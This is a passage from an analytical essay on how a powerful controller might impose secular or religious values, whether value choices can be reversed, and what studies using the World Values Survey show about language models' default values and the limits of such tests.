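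The case in the last row would cause the most conflict, and the surveys give only a rough idea of how many believers it covers. Many Muslims who favour sharia want it only for Muslims, and a controller could grant that with little effect on anyone else. But people who think abortion is killing want it stopped everywhere.

Secular people also make universal demands. Someone who thinks every girl has a right to an education and to choose her husband won't be satisfied if these rights stop at the edge of a religious settlement. Giving each group its own galaxy would satisfy neither, because both care about what happens to people in the other's galaxy.

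A rich controller would not necessarily grant a request just because it was cheap. A secular controller might be able to build mosques for next to nothing, but it would do so only if it wanted to. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their wealth without reducing it, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount.

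### Reversing a wrong choice

If nobody knows which values are right, a controller could try to keep its options open. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. Yudkowsky similarly wants the first step to avoid irreversible changes. He starts from humanity's collective wishes because a collective can later hand power to individuals, whereas individuals with fixed rights might never agree to give it back.

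Neither writer says whether a secular or a religious mistake would be harder to correct. A ban can end quickly if someone has the power to lift it, as Romania's abortion ban did in 1989, but lifting it does not undo the deaths it caused. A tradition that has died out may be impossible to restore. The Theravada Buddhist order of nuns disappeared about a thousand years ago, and many senior monks deny that anyone can revive it, because its traditional rules require existing nuns to take part in ordaining new ones. A secular controller could do permanent damage of this kind without persecuting anyone, simply by letting small religions die out.

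Keeping options open also does harm, and what counts as harm depends on what one believes. An opponent of abortion will count the abortions that take place while humanity decides, and a believer may count the souls lost in that time. A gay man who lives his whole life under a "temporary" ban gains nothing when his grandchildren's generation lifts it.

### How language models answer values surveys

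No controller can write a rule for every case, and an AI that governed on its behalf would have to decide the rest. Suppose AI judges handle ten million family disputes a year and the written rules settle 99% of them. The other 100,000 would depend on the AI's defaults, meaning how it decides without instructions.

Researchers have looked for such defaults by giving language models questions from the World Values Survey. Mohammad Atari and colleagues in 2023, and Yan Tao and colleagues in 2024, found that the answers from OpenAI's models were much like those of people in secular, self-expressive Western countries.

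Models made in China lean this way too. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared models' answers with those of people in the survey's seventh wave and in a questionnaire on moral principles, and found that the models leaned towards American values. Choosing a model made in China, telling a model to answer as a Chinese person or asking in Chinese reduced the lean only slightly. The cause is uncertain because companies don't publish their training data. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI's own models lean this way.

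A model that answered like an average American would not be especially secular, however. It would be near the middle of Pew's range on the importance of religion, far from both more religious Bangladesh and more secular Japan.

Newer studies cover more languages and more recent models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested whether naming a country moves a model's answers towards those of that country's people. It put 101 survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages and for 13 countries, and collected 21,008 responses using several versions of the prompt. The countries include Egypt, Jordan, Kenya and India, but not Indonesia, Nigeria or Bangladesh, where opinion on religion or sexual conduct is among the furthest from that of the West.

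A model's defaults are different from its knowledge of what other people think. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested that knowledge by asking models to answer for particular countries in particular survey waves. It then used the same formula to place their answers and the real ones on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The models represented differences between countries accurately but were unreliable about changes over time. An AI that tried to respect local opinion might therefore apply norms that people had already abandoned. In Kenya, for example, it could treat disapproval of divorce as the national view, although most Kenyans no longer disapprove.

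### How far to trust these tests

Survey answers are an unreliable guide to a model's defaults. Mohsinul Kabir and colleagues, in *Break the Checkbox* (2025), found that reordering the answer options could change a model's answer, and that models matched human cultures better when they could answer freely. So a small difference between two models' survey answers may reflect the test more than the models.

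The wording of a prompt also affects what a model's answers show. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and other models in English and simplified Chinese. Prompts that didn't name a country described the model as "an average person answering a survey question". American answers to this prompt may show whom the model treats as average, rather than how it would decide a case itself.

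Some of the questions also make little sense for a machine. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that parts of the survey concern people's experience more than their values. A chatbot that claims to be happy moves towards Sweden on the map's self-expression axis, but this doesn't show how it would treat a gay couple. Its answers on God, abortion and homosexuality are more relevant here than its position on the map.

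Asking a model what to do in a realistic situation may work better. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) converts the probability of each choice into a score on the survey's scale. If a model has a 70% chance of choosing the more accepting response in a scenario about homosexuality, it scores 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3 out of 10. Choosing a response in a scenario is closer to what an AI judge would do, though a model might still decide differently in a real dispute between two families.

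A controller could also change the defaults. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to answer one survey question as people of different backgrounds, then trained them further on the kinds of people they had imitated worst. A controller with far more resources could presumably train a model towards almost any set of norms, including those of a strict religious school.

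If the Western lean in these tests carries over to real decisions, a secular liberal controller could leave gaps in the rules and still get roughly the decisions it wanted. A religious controller would have to find the gaps and train the model to fill them as it wished, or its own AI courts might side with a daughter who wanted to leave the faith. Such rulings would give dissenters some protection, as reluctant officials sometimes did under earlier regimes, but only until the controller noticed and retrained the model.
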